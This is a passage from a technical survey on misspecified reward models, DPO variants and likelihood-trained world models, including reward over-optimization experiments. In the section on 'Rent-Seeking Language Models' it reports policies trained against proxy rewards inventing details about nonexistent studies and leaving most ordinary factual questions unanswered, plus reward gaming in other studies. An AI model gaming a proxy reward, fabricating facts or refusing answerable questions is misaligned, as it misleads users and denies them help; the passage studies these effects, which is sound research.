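Another option is online DPO, which collects comparisons between new responses from the policy as it trains. Shi and colleagues prove that its loss approximates the RLHF objective if the pairs are sampled in a suitable way and the implicit rewards are already close to the true ones. The logistic curve gives less weight to pairs with large score differences, and the sampling corrects for this. But even with this sampling, online DPO also stays at t = 0 in a version of the example with two good responses.

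Online DPO can help when both families are misspecified. Suppose the rewards are 24, 12 and 0, β is 1, t must lie between −2 and 2, and the reward model has the same restriction as the policy. Ordinary DPO and two-stage RLHF both end at t ≈ 0.76, with an expected reward of 15.8. They stop there because comparisons of response 2 with response 3 favor response 2, which pushes t down. In online DPO, response 2 becomes rarer as t rises, and so do those comparisons. Training then reaches the upper limit, t = 2, with an expected reward of 21.0.

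### Is the policy usually the weaker part?

Shi and colleagues argue that a policy has a harder job than a reward model of the same size. A reward model scores a finished response. A policy must choose each token before it knows how the response will end, so it has to account for every way the reference policy might continue. In the optimal policy, the reference probability of each token is multiplied by exp(q/β), where

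q = β log E_ref[exp(r/β)]

and the average runs over the reference policy's continuations after that token.

For example, suppose a response can begin with X or Y and β is 1. After X, the reference policy writes an ending worth 3 in 10% of cases and one worth 0 in the rest. After Y, every ending is worth 1. The average reward is 0.3 after X and 1 after Y, but q is about 1.07 for X and 1 for Y. The optimal policy slightly favors X because it can make the good ending much more likely after X. The policy's first-token probabilities therefore have to account for how likely a good ending is, while a reward model only has to score the ending correctly once it is written.

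Mixing the reward with the reference policy's behavior can also make the reward harder to learn from limited data. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token responses in which the reward is sparse, meaning it depends on only k of d features. With n comparisons, a method that looks for sparse rewards can learn it with an error proportional to k log(d)/n. DPO's error is at least proportional to d/n, because the scores its policy must learn are no longer sparse. When d = 1,000 and k = 10, k log d is only about 69. Neither family is misspecified here, so DPO's disadvantage comes only from having limited data.

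Shi and colleagues tested the predictions about misspecification with GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model, using an existing harmlessness classifier as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing half of its layers and the reward model by training only its last layers. Two-stage RLHF did better when only the policy was weak, and online DPO did better when only the reward model was weak. Online DPO also did better when both were weak, which they attribute to the reward model being weaker than the policy. The results match the theory, but the experiments are small, and in the runs with a strong reward model, RLHF was given the true reward instead of having to learn one.

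### Why online training wins in practice

Swamy and colleagues proved that two-stage RLHF and DPO give the same policy under certain conditions, and they trained Pythia models to summarize text under conditions close to those. They started the reward model and the policy from the same checkpoint and trained them on the same human comparisons. For online DPO, they then sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the policy, used the reward model to pick the best and the worst, and trained on that pair with the ordinary DPO loss. Online DPO still beat offline DPO, and in one set of runs its win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was 10 to 12 points higher whatever fraction of the data they used.

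They explain this result with a gap between generation and verification. If judging a summary is simpler than writing one, training a good reward model can take fewer comparisons than training a good policy. Reinforcement learning, or online DPO, then only has to search among policies that are optimal for some simple reward. The reward models did predict held-out comparisons better than implicit rewards trained on the same data. Reward models much smaller than the policy were also about as good as full-sized ones at picking the best of several summaries.

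Swamy and colleagues then removed the gap in two ways. First, they used two-word summaries, which are hardly more difficult to write than to judge. Online training gained at most about one percentage point. Second, they replaced the human preferences with a score for overlap with a reference summary. A reward model can learn this score only by effectively memorizing the references, and a policy that had memorized them could write them out. Online training gained nothing in this setting.

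A competing explanation concerns coverage, meaning how much of what a policy might write appears in the data. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes a theorem by Song and colleagues that offline methods such as DPO need data covering every policy in the family, while online methods need to cover only the best one. But DPO can make the policy worse even with good coverage, as in the three-response example, where the reference policy gives each response a probability of one third.

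Misspecification and the generation–verification gap lead to different predictions for very large datasets. Swamy and colleagues expect online training's advantage to disappear with unlimited comparisons, while Gopalan and colleagues' theorem implies that some of it can remain if the policy can't express the true reward. The steady gap between online and offline DPO in the summarization experiment doesn't settle the question, because Swamy and colleagues think learning the best policy fully would take far more data than they had. Both methods trained policies from the same family, so that family evidently contained a better policy than the one offline DPO found. Offline DPO could have missed it because it had too few comparisons or because the comparisons weighted the wrong pairs.

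### Likelihood displacement

Even without misspecification, DPO can also lower the log-probability of preferred responses while the training loss falls, which *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls likelihood displacement. This can happen because the loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two responses change relative to each other. If the preferred response falls from 10% to 5% and the rejected one from 10% to 1%, the difference in implicit reward rises from 0 to 1.6 (with β = 1), and the loss falls. The two responses have lost 14 percentage points of probability, and that pair's loss doesn't determine which other responses gain it.

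When DPO lowers the probability of the preferred response, the lost probability sometimes goes to harmful responses. In experiments that trained models on a single prompt with one-token responses, *Unintentional Unalignment* found that when the two responses were similar in meaning, the tokens that gained the most probability were often opposite in meaning to the preferred one. A model trained to prefer one way of saying no over another could become more likely to say yes. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses also fell sharply on test data, and likewise attributes this to pairs that are too similar.

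Lowering the preferred response's probability is sometimes correct. Suppose three responses start out equally likely and have rewards of 1, 0 and 3. The first is preferred to the second, but with β = 1 the optimal policy lowers the first's probability from 33% to 11%, because the third has a much higher reward.

Researchers usually explain displacement through individual gradient steps. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that a step raises a response's probability when its true chance of winning, given the pairs it appears in, exceeds the chance the current policy implies. The failure in the three-response example occurs at the exact minimum of the loss, so it doesn't depend on the optimizer. The pattern also differs, because the best response loses probability while a worse one gains it.

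A remedy for displacement may therefore not fix misspecification. DPOP encourages the model to keep preferred responses likely, but when trained on 50 comparisons of responses 1 and 3 and 5 comparisons of each other pair, it still made the best response the least likely of the three. The expected reward was 0.97, above DPO's 0.90 but below the untrained policy's.

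## What does a world model trained by likelihood get right and wrong?

A world model lets a planner compare actions without trying them. When developers fit it by maximum likelihood, every part of the next state counts toward the loss, including parts that don't affect which action is best.

Suppose a robot's camera records the positions of its gripper and of a curtain moving in a draft, which have standard deviations of 1 cm and 10 cm. Earlier frames determine both positions exactly, but the network is so small that it can learn to predict only one. Predicting the gripper removes 1 of the 101 square centimeters of average squared error, while predicting the curtain removes 100. A network trained on squared error therefore learns to predict the curtain, although the curtain's position is useless for planning a grasp.

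Letting the network learn the variance of its predictions does not change the outcome. If the best prediction of either position is off by about 0.1 cm, predicting the gripper raises the log-likelihood by log(1/0.1), or 2.3 nats, and predicting the curtain raises it by log(10/0.1), or 4.6 nats. Rare events have little influence on the average log-likelihood. If the gripper drops an object once in 10,000 transitions, a model that gives each drop a probability of only 1% loses less than 0.0005 nats per transition on average.

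The usual justification for likelihood is a bound on how far a model can misjudge a policy. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a version of it. Let ε be the average KL divergence between the real and modeled transitions in the data. For the policy that collected the data, the error in the predicted total reward is at most

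√2 γ R √ε / (1 − γ)²

where R is the largest possible reward per step and γ is the discount factor. A perfect model makes no error. But with γ = 0.99 and R = 1, total reward cannot exceed 100, and guaranteeing an error below 10 requires ε to be below about 0.0000005 nats, which a misspecified model may never reach. The bound also gets looser for policies that differ from the one that collected the data.

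### Better predictions, worse control

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 of a simulated running robot called the half-cheetah, then let a planner use each model to control the system. Models that assigned higher likelihood to recordings of expert runs tended to earn more reward, but they found no clear trend between reward and likelihood on data covering the whole range of states.

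They also searched for a model that predicts well but leads the planner to act badly. They started with a cart model that let the planner earn a reward of 176, and adjusted only the last layer, about 1% of the parameters, to lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98, and the likelihood rose slightly. This proves that such models exist, but not that ordinary training produces them. Because the cart's physics is simple, limited data may explain these results better than misspecification does.

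As a remedy, Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to transitions near an expert's trajectory. This helped with small datasets but made results more variable with large ones. The method also requires a good trajectory in advance, which developers often don't have.

### Training on errors in value

A planner that looks one step ahead scores action a in state s as

r(s, a) + γ Σ p̂(s′|s, a) V(s′)

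where r is the reward, p̂ is the model and V(s′) is the value of the next state, meaning the total future reward the agent can expect from there. The sum runs over possible next states. The model affects the score only through this sum, so Farahmand and colleagues proposed in 2017 to train it on errors in the sum. Voelcker, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the loss for a given V as the average over recorded states and actions of

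[Σ p(s′|s, a) V(s′) − Σ p̂(s′|s, a) V(s′)]²

where p is the real transition distribution. If this loss is zero, planning with the model gives the same one-step scores as planning with the real environment. The loss does not depend on any feature of the next state that leaves the average value unchanged, such as the position of the curtain. In the extreme case where all states have the same value, every model has zero loss, as *Equivalence Between Wasserstein and Value-Aware Loss for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out.

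*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the model with the highest likelihood leads to the worse action. An agent chooses between two programs. Running either one produces a log of eleven yes-or-no entries. One entry records whether the program succeeded, and the other ten are irrelevant. Every model in the family must use a single probability θ per program for all eleven entries.

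| | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True chance of success | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| True chance of "yes" on each irrelevant entry | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| θ with the highest likelihood | 0.16 | 0.85 |
| Log loss with that θ (nats) | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| θ with the lowest value-aware loss | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Log loss with that θ (nats) | 15.2 | 11.8 |

The θ that maximizes likelihood is the average frequency of "yes" over the eleven entries, which for program 1 is (0.8 + 10 × 0.1)/11. An agent that relies on this model picks program 2 and succeeds 30% of the time instead of 80%. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, the value-aware loss for each program is the squared difference between θ and the true chance of success. Minimizing this loss leads the agent to pick program 1, but the resulting model predicts the logs very poorly. With these numbers, a single irrelevant entry would be enough to make the likelihood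 fit lead to the wrong choice.

Many different models can have zero value-aware loss. If an action can lead to 1,000 different states, 999 numbers specify their probabilities, and matching the average of one value function removes only one degree of freedom. Grimm and colleagues call two models value-equivalent if they give the same one-step update for every policy and value function in a chosen set. Rawat (2026) explains in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that as the sets of policies and functions grow, fewer models are value-equivalent to the environment, until only the true dynamics remain.

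The original method minimized the worst error over a class of functions, because developers don't know the right value function while they are training the model. If the class contains every function whose slope is at most C, the loss for each state and action is C² times the squared Wasserstein distance, according to *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026). This distance measures how far probability has to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. A confident prediction that is off by 1 mm therefore has a much smaller loss than one that is off by 1 m, whereas KL divergence can be infinite for both.

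A later version uses the agent's current estimate of V. The best-known system of this kind is MuZero, which learns to predict rewards, values and the planner's choice of moves, but not the observations. Rawat notes that MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules.

### The same total error, 97% and 37% success

Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, measured how much it matters where a model makes its errors. Their agent moves on an 8-by-8 grid, where it has 60 steps to pick up a key, open a door in a wall and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the state. Six affect decisions: the coordinates of the agent and the key, whether the agent is carrying the key, and whether the door is open. The other six describe a color that stays fixed during each run, a bit that flips at every step, and two moving distractors.

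They tested 55 models with the same planner. They made 48 by adding noise to the true rules of the grid, combining eight noise levels on the relevant numbers with six on the irrelevant ones. The other seven were neural networks trained on recorded moves. The planner tried all sequences of up to four actions and scored the predicted outcomes using exact values for the task.

Total error is the average squared error over all twelve numbers in ten-step predictions. Decision-relevant error covers only the six relevant numbers and weights each by how much changing it alters the value. Across the 55 models, planning success had a rank correlation of −0.25 with total error and −0.84 with decision-relevant error. Among the 48 noisy models, the correlations were −0.32 and −0.98.

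| Noise on relevant numbers (grid cells) | Noise on irrelevant numbers | Total error | Decision-relevant error | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.020 | 0 | 97% |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.151 | 0 | 97% |
| 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.152 | 0.235 | 37% |
| 0 | 1.2 | 1.864 | 0 | 97% |

The two middle models have total errors within 1% of each other, but one succeeds 97% of the time and the other 37%. The model in the last row has twelve times as much total error as the one that succeeds 37% of the time, yet it plans as well as a model with no added noise. Very small noise on the relevant numbers also didn't affect success, because the planner rounds positions to the nearest cell. The same noise on those numbers did more damage when the planner looked further ahead, since errors accumulate over imagined steps.

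Part of this result is true by definition, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The planner never uses the irrelevant numbers, so errors in them can't affect its choices. The experiment shows how large the effect can be. Training on total squared error would barely favor the better of the two middle models.

Which errors matter also depends on the task. In a second task, the color determines which of two squares is the goal, and the other square becomes a hazard. Wang and colleagues compared a model with noise on the color to a model with equal noise on the flipping bit. The model with the noisy color had slightly lower total error (0.310 versus 0.333). Both models succeeded 97% of the time in the original task, but in the second task the model with the noisy color succeeded only 82% of the time, while the other stayed at 97%. Wang and colleagues describe this as a reversal of rankings, although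 the two models had tied in the original task.

A small average error can also hide failures on rare events. One neural network learned from 12,000 random moves, which seldom included picking up the key. When the agent picked it up, the network predicted a value of 0.19 for "carrying the key", below the 0.5 needed to open the door. Every plan that led through the door therefore appeared to fail, and the agent never reached the goal. Yet the network's average error was small for every number it predicted, and its total error matched that of noisy models that succeeded 97% of the time.

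Decision-relevant error is also an average, and it did not correctly rank the seven trained networks by success rate. Networks with larger errors of either kind tended to succeed slightly more often. The network trained without the irrelevant numbers had the lowest error by both measures but succeeded only 4% of the time, because its predictions drifted into states unlike its training data. Giving extra weight to key pickups and door openings produced the highest success rate, 79%, but uniform weights gave 75%, and the difference is well within the margin of error.

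The measure also requires knowing in advance which numbers are relevant. When Wang and colleagues tried to estimate relevance from data, about 40% of the weight went to irrelevant numbers, and the resulting measure predicted success no better than total error did. Wrongly counting just the color as relevant weakened the correlation among the noisy models from −0.98 to −0.45.

### Where value-aware training has failed

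*Model-Advantage and Value-Aware Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that existing value-aware losses performed poorly with neural networks, confirming negative results from 2020. It identified outdated value estimates as a key cause.

Voelcker, Liao and colleagues explain this by noting that many states can share the same value. A network can therefore reach a low loss by predicting a state far from the data, where the value estimate is meaningless but happens to match that of the true next state. The match disappears when the agent updates its value estimate. In their experiment with a swinging pendulum, a neural network trained this way fitted the initial value function but diverged rapidly once that function changed, while a linear model stayed stable.

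They propose a loss that compares the prediction ŝ with the recorded next state s′, giving extra weight to the dimensions that affect value most:

Σⱼ (∂V/∂sⱼ)² (ŝⱼ − s′ⱼ)²

The derivatives come from V at the recorded state, so the loss never uses the value of an unfamiliar state. In the robot example, the curtain would have a weight of zero. On a simulated one-legged robot, the loss did no better than maximum likelihood when the model used the usual network. With a much smaller network, the likelihood-trained model failed completely, while the value-weighted one kept almost all of its performance. The value-weighted model also did much better when the observations included 15 irrelevant dimensions. With 20, neither method could reliably keep the robot upright, because the value estimate no longer separated relevant dimensions from irrelevant ones.

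Value-aware losses have another problem if the model predicts at random among several outcomes. Suppose a ball rolls right 70% of the time and left 30% of the time, and that right is worth 10 and left is worth 0. MuZero-style training draws one outcome from the model, compares its value with that of the recorded outcome and squares the difference. If the model predicts right with probability p, the two outcomes differ with probability 0.3p + 0.7(1 − p), so the average loss is

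100 × [0.3p + 0.7(1 − p)] = 70 − 40p

This is lowest at p = 1. The trained model predicts that the ball always rolls right, so it estimates the average value as 10 instead of 7. Maximum likelihood would give the correct p = 0.7.

*Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) proves that this bias toward low-variance models is general. The paper's correction draws several outcomes from the model and subtracts the variance of their values, which restores p = 0.7 in the example. It clearly improved MuZero-style training on simulated humanoid robots but made less difference on simulated dogs.

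They also prove that, under certain continuity conditions, a model that always predicts a single outcome can be enough. It only has to predict a state whose value equals the average, such as one worth 7 in the ball example. That state might not resemble anything that actually happens.

In their experiments, a value-aware loss trained reliably with a modern architecture, and was more stable than in the earlier experiments. But on the humanoid tasks it achieved almost nothing until they added a second loss for predicting an encoded version of the next state, so value-aware training still needed some ordinary prediction.

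### Choosing what a language agent predicts

Language agents that search the web or use software face the same problem, because most of the text they receive has little to do with their next decision. Some developers train an agent to predict this text while it learns from task rewards, to teach it the effects of its actions. In *Model What Matters*, Ran, Chen and colleagues (2026) train the agent to predict only part of the text.

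The method splits each observation into units, such as the sentences of a retrieved document. For each unit, it calculates how probable the agent's actual next response would be if the observation contained only that unit. It trains the agent to predict only the units that score at least half a standard deviation above the average for that observation. Text that the agent already predicts well gets less weight. The agent still reads the full observation when it acts.

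The table compares this method with reinforcement learning alone and with ECHO, a method that predicts everything. The question-answering rows give the percentage of answers that exactly match the reference, and the shopping rows give the percentage of successful purchases. Multi-step questions require facts from several documents.

| Language model and task | Reinforcement learning only | Plus predicting everything | Plus predicting selected text |
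|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, simple questions | 44.6 | 44.3 | 45.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, multi-step questions | 18.9 | 17.7 | 22.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, online shopping | 37.8 | 40.4 | 43.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, simple questions | 45.9 | 48.8 | 50.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, multi-step questions | 35.8 | 38.2 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, online shopping | 43.8 | 45.0 | 47.2 |

Predicting everything helped the larger model on all three tasks but slightly hurt the smaller one on questions, as one would expect if capacity is the limit. But the evidence for harm is thin. The multi-step score is an average over four test sets, one of which has only 125 questions, and five of those questions account for most of the drop from 18.9 to 17.7. Without that test set, predicting everything lowers the average only from 18.8 to 18.5, while selection raises it to 21.2, so the benefit of selection is more convincing than the harm from predicting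 everything. Ran and colleagues also note that the score they give each sentence measures correlation, so a sentence that misled the agent can score as highly as one that helped it.

Lee and colleagues go further and predict only the decision. Their agents write machine-learning programs and must choose which to run, since a single run can take hours. They prove that predicting a program's run first can never beat the best possible rule for choosing directly from the same information, because the prediction adds no new evidence. The theorem doesn't show which approach works better for a real network of limited size.

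A 9-billion-parameter model was trained on 5,000 pairs of programs, labeled by which one scored higher when executed. It picked the better program in 79.4% of 12,438 held-out pairs, and in 71.5% of the pairs where both programs were new to it. General-purpose language models picked the better program in 53–62% of the held-out pairs, but they had no training on these results, so much of the gap may come from the extra data. A fairer test would compare this model with one trained to predict full logs from the same runs.

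Lee and colleagues' model is also fit by maximum likelihood, minimizing cross-entropy on which program won. Its accuracy falls short of the best possible by at most √(2ε), where ε is now the excess loss in nats. The bound is useful here because the model is trained to predict only the decision that matters.

### The case for predicting everything

Developers can train a world model by likelihood before they have chosen a task or a reward. They can also reuse it for other tasks, which Wei and colleagues list among the advantages of learning a model. A model of the grid that learned to disregard color in the original task would have to learn about color for the second task. Value-aware models may also depend heavily on the policy they were trained with. Wang and colleagues cite a study by He and colleagues, which found that MuZero's model was accurate on the trajectories it was trained on but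 poor for unfamiliar policies.

Likelihood also works well in practice when the network is large enough. The Dreamer systems use likelihood to learn to reconstruct observations and predict rewards, then train a policy on experience simulated by the learned model. Rawat reports that DreamerV3 used the same settings for more than 150 tasks, including obtaining a diamond in the video game *Minecraft* from scratch.

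Models that never reconstruct observations can do even better on some tasks. TD-MPC2 learns an encoding of each observation and predicts the next encoding, the reward and the value. According to Rawat, it outperformed DreamerV3 at comparable sizes across 104 simulated control tasks. TD-MPC2 is a compromise between the two approaches. It still predicts the next state, but in an encoding that rewards and values help shape.

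In *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that the right standard depends on what a model is for. Realistic images are a reasonable goal for a model that generates video. For a model that helps a robot choose actions, they recommend testing whether it predicts the consequences of different actions and ranks policies correctly. They surveyed recent video-based world models and found that researchers often cite image quality as evidence that a model is useful for decisions, which repeats the mismatch Lambert and colleagues described in 2020.

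## What happens when a later training stage optimizes against a misspecified fit?

Developers usually fit a reward model so that they can train a policy to score highly on it, and a world model so that a planner can search it for the best plan. Maximum likelihood keeps the fit's average error low on the training data, but that policy training or planning then favors whatever the fit scores highest, including responses or plans that it scores too high.

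### Low average error, bad policy

Suppose a response can be short, medium or long, with true rewards of 0, 1 and −3. The policy that generated the training pairs produces short and medium responses 49.5% of the time each and long ones 1% of the time. The judges follow a Bradley-Terry model exactly, but the reward model's score must be w times the length, with the lengths coded as 0, 1 and 2. With unlimited comparisons, maximum likelihood gives w = 0.78. The resulting reward model scores long responses highest, even though they are the worst, yet it ranks 96% of the pairs with different lengths correctly because nearly all of them compare short with medium.

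The table shows what KL-regularized reinforcement learning does with these scores if the policy can be any distribution.

| β | Short, medium, long | KL from reference (nats) | Fitted reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 49.5%, 49.5%, 1% | 0 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 30%, 67%, 3% | 0.08 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 16%, 77%, 7% | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| 0.2 | 1%, 49%, 50% | 1.90 | 1.16 | −1.00 |
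| 0.1 | 0%, 2%, 98% | 4.43 | 1.55 | −2.92 |

The fitted reward rises with each row of the table, while the true reward rises slightly and then collapses. Researchers call this pattern over-optimization. As 1/β increases, the true reward changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the fitted reward under the current policy. Under the reference policy the covariance is 0.15, so optimization raises the true reward at first. By β = 0.2 the covariance is −0.79, because the policy now mostly chooses between medium and long responses, which the reward model ranks in the wrong order.

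*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example, in which the output with the highest fitted reward has a probability of only 2% before optimization. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the general problem. Training reduces the plain average error over the reference distribution, but the quality of the final policy depends on an exponentially weighted average of that error.

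In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) show that for any fixed data distribution that covers every possible action, a low enough average error in the reward model guarantees low regret. Regret is the amount by which a policy's true reward falls short of the best achievable. But for any fixed error level, however small, some realistic data distributions allow a reward model that accurate to produce a policy with high regret. They show that similar problems persist when training penalizes distance from a reference policy.

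The proof is short when there is a single prompt and the policy picks the response with the highest score. Let ε be the average absolute error and m the probability of the rarest response in the data. The policy can choose wrongly only if the reward model overrates its choice, underrates the best response, or both. Those two errors add up to at most ε/m, so the regret is also at most ε/m. With a million equally likely responses, guaranteeing a regret below 1 requires an average error below one in a million. Conversely, a reward model can greatly overrate a rare response without raising its average error much. In the length example, raising the long response's score from its true reward of −3 to just above the medium one's adds only about 0.04 to the average error.

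### What a KL penalty guarantees

A KL penalty does give a guarantee if the reward error is small everywhere. Suppose the fitted reward is within ζ of the true reward for every prompt and response, and the policy can be any distribution. The policy trained on the fitted reward then loses at most

ζ²/(2β)

compared with the best policy, where both are judged by true reward minus the KL penalty. With ζ = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the loss is at most 0.05. Halving the penalty doubles the bound.

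Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, prove a bound of this kind for a learner that improves its reward model as it goes. In each round it sees a prompt, responds and receives a noisy reward. It refits the reward model by least squares, then adds a bonus to the scores of responses it knows little about. Over T rounds, the total regret is at most a constant times

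(1/β) × [d log(N T/δ) + Tζ²]

where N is the number of candidate reward functions, d measures how hard the class is to explore and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. If some candidate is exactly right, ζ is zero and only the first term remains. Otherwise the second term adds about ζ²/β per round, and this part of the bound does not shrink with more data. For tasks with H steps, the corresponding term grows as H³.

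Here ζ is the best candidate's largest error over all prompts and responses, and maximum likelihood does not control it. In the length example, the average error is 0.15, but the score of the long response is 4.6 too high, so the bound is not useful. The algorithm also requires a value for ζ in advance, although Hong and colleagues note that a second procedure could choose among several guesses.

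Other guarantees replace the worst error with coverage, a measure of how well one policy's responses cover another's. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) bounds how well the policy trained on the fitted reward covers the truly optimal one. If every score is off by at most 0.1, the optimal policy makes its own responses, on average, at most 7.4 times as likely as the trained policy does at β = 0.1, and at most about 485 million times as likely at β = 0.01. A pessimistic policy, which discounts rewards that the data support poorly, needs data that cover the best policy rather than every policy. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) points out that a pessimistic learner also needs a useful upper limit on its own misspecification.

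A KL penalty can fail completely if the reward error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that some policies then get an arbitrarily high fitted reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t². A policy that raises the total probability of errors above 1,000 to 1% gains more than 10 in average reward, with a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats. A policy that instead raises the probability of errors above a million to one in 100,000 gains as much with a divergence of only 0.00015 nats. Almost all of its responses are the same as before, so their true quality barely changes.

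Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty makes the true reward grow without bound if the true reward has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it. The scores from two open reward models they tested looked light-tailed, which suggests that the errors are too. Independence is the more doubtful condition, as they acknowledge. In the length example, the errors are bounded and therefore light-tailed, but they are not independent of the true reward, because the worst response is also the most overrated.

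### When the reward is right but the policy cannot match the target

Reinforcement learning can go wrong even with a perfect reward, because the policy family may not contain the target distribution of the reverse KL projection. Dymetman analyzes this for binary rewards, where a program gives 1 to answers that pass a check and 0 to all others.

The target multiplies the base model's probability of every passing answer by e^(1/β) and then rescales. If the base model passes 35% of the time, the target passes about 99% of the time at β = 0.2. As β approaches zero, the target approaches the filtered model, which is the base model restricted to passing answers, with their relative probabilities unchanged. The filtered model can't be the target of a reverse KL projection, because ordinary language models give every answer some probability, which makes their reverse KL divergence from it infinite.

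The objective prefers policy π′ to policy π if

(pass rate of π′ − pass rate of π) > β × [KL(π′||base) − KL(π||base)]

When β is small, a slightly higher pass rate outweighs a large loss of diversity. In one of Dymetman's examples, three of five answers pass, and the filtered model gives them probabilities of 20%, 44% and 36%. One policy keeps these proportions and passes 93% of the time. Another passes 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single answer. When β is below 0.064, the second policy scores higher on the objective.

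The earlier example of three-token sequences with matching ends shows what this does to a restricted family, whose policies see only the previous token. The filtered model spreads its probability over nine matching sequences. Dymetman trained policies by gradient ascent with exact gradients and got these results:

| β | Most likely sequences |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 000 (37%), with the rest spread over about 19 sequences |
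| 0.2 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 000 (97%), 020 (1.7%), 010 (0.5%) |
| 0.05 | 000 (99.3%) |

At β = 0.2, the policy favors matching sequences that it can write by copying the previous token. It gives almost no probability to the other six matching sequences, which have about 49% of the probability under the filtered model. The same pattern appeared with eight random base models.

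Misspecification explains only part of the collapse that Dymetman attributes to it. A policy in this family can choose the first token at random and copy it twice, which matches every time and still uses three sequences. If it uses them in the base model's proportions, it is closer to the base model than a policy that always writes 000, so it scores higher on the objective at any β. The exact projection therefore keeps about three of the nine sequences, and the final collapse onto one must come from gradient ascent getting stuck.

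Projecting the filtered model onto the family with forward KL instead amounts to maximum-likelihood fine-tuning on base-model answers that pass the check. As reported earlier, the resulting policy produces a matching sequence only 39% of the time, but it keeps much more of the variety. Losing that variety matters little to a user who wants one correct answer, but someone who samples many attempts at a hard problem needs them to differ.

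Dymetman calls the collapse a qualitative prediction rather than a guarantee. The prediction fits several studies in which this kind of training made the model more accurate on a single attempt but less likely to solve a problem at least once in many attempts, sometimes less likely than the base model. Kruszewski and colleagues, whose work Dymetman reviews, trained models with divergences that lie between forward and reverse KL, and found that outputs were more diverse when the divergence was closer to forward KL.

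### Experiments on over-optimization

Measuring over-optimization with human judges takes a great many labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model, which labeled the comparisons and scored the final policies. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the labels and optimized against those. With reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed the curve

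d(a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b depend on the proxy's size and data. The curve rises and then falls. It peaks at about 14% of the KL divergence at which the whole gain has disappeared.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the proxy because human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture. The setup therefore deliberately imitates misspecification. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve also describes DPO and related methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold reward.

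Recent experiments show a milder pattern under ordinary KL penalties. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen and Llama policies for 600 steps against proxies built on the same two model families. By the end, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in gold reward. But gold reward leveled off rather than collapsing, and it fell noticeably only in a run with a weaker penalty.

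Neither proxy could check facts, and the policies learned different behavior from each. The Qwen proxy gave high scores to confident, specific answers. When asked about studies, laws and companies that do not exist, policies trained against it invented details in 97% to 100% of cases, compared with 83% and 95% before reinforcement learning. The Llama proxy gave high scores to answers that looked diligent. Policies trained against it invented details much less often, but left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look the answer up.

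Some of the error in such experiments comes from limited data. When Wang and colleagues picked the best of 64 responses by proxy reward, the unsupported share of the gain fell from 42% for proxies trained on 5,000 comparisons to 25% with 20,000 and 17% with 80,000. The part due to misspecification is the share that would remain with unlimited comparisons, which the experiment does not measure.

Average scores can also hide the damage. *CriticHack* (2026) reports robot policies whose success rate rose under a learned visual reward while one kind of failure became more common. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal-reasoning model's proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while its true reward stayed near zero, and its answers became about 87 words longer.

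The covariance rule from the length example also works on real language models, at least for a while. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed how much a reward model favored features such as headers and lists, then ran reinforcement learning 54 times. Before each run, they used responses from the current policy to compute the covariance between each feature and the change in reward. Across the six edits they analyzed, these covariances correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes in the features for which the forecast was consistent, and explained 82% of the size of the changes after 200 steps.

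They used the same method to forecast the gap between proxy and gold reward. Over the first 30 steps, it ranked the edits almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.94. By step 200, the order of the artificial edits had reversed, though three real upgrades of the reward model kept their order. When they recomputed the covariance later in training, it had sometimes changed sign, as it does in the length example.

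### Collecting fresh comparisons

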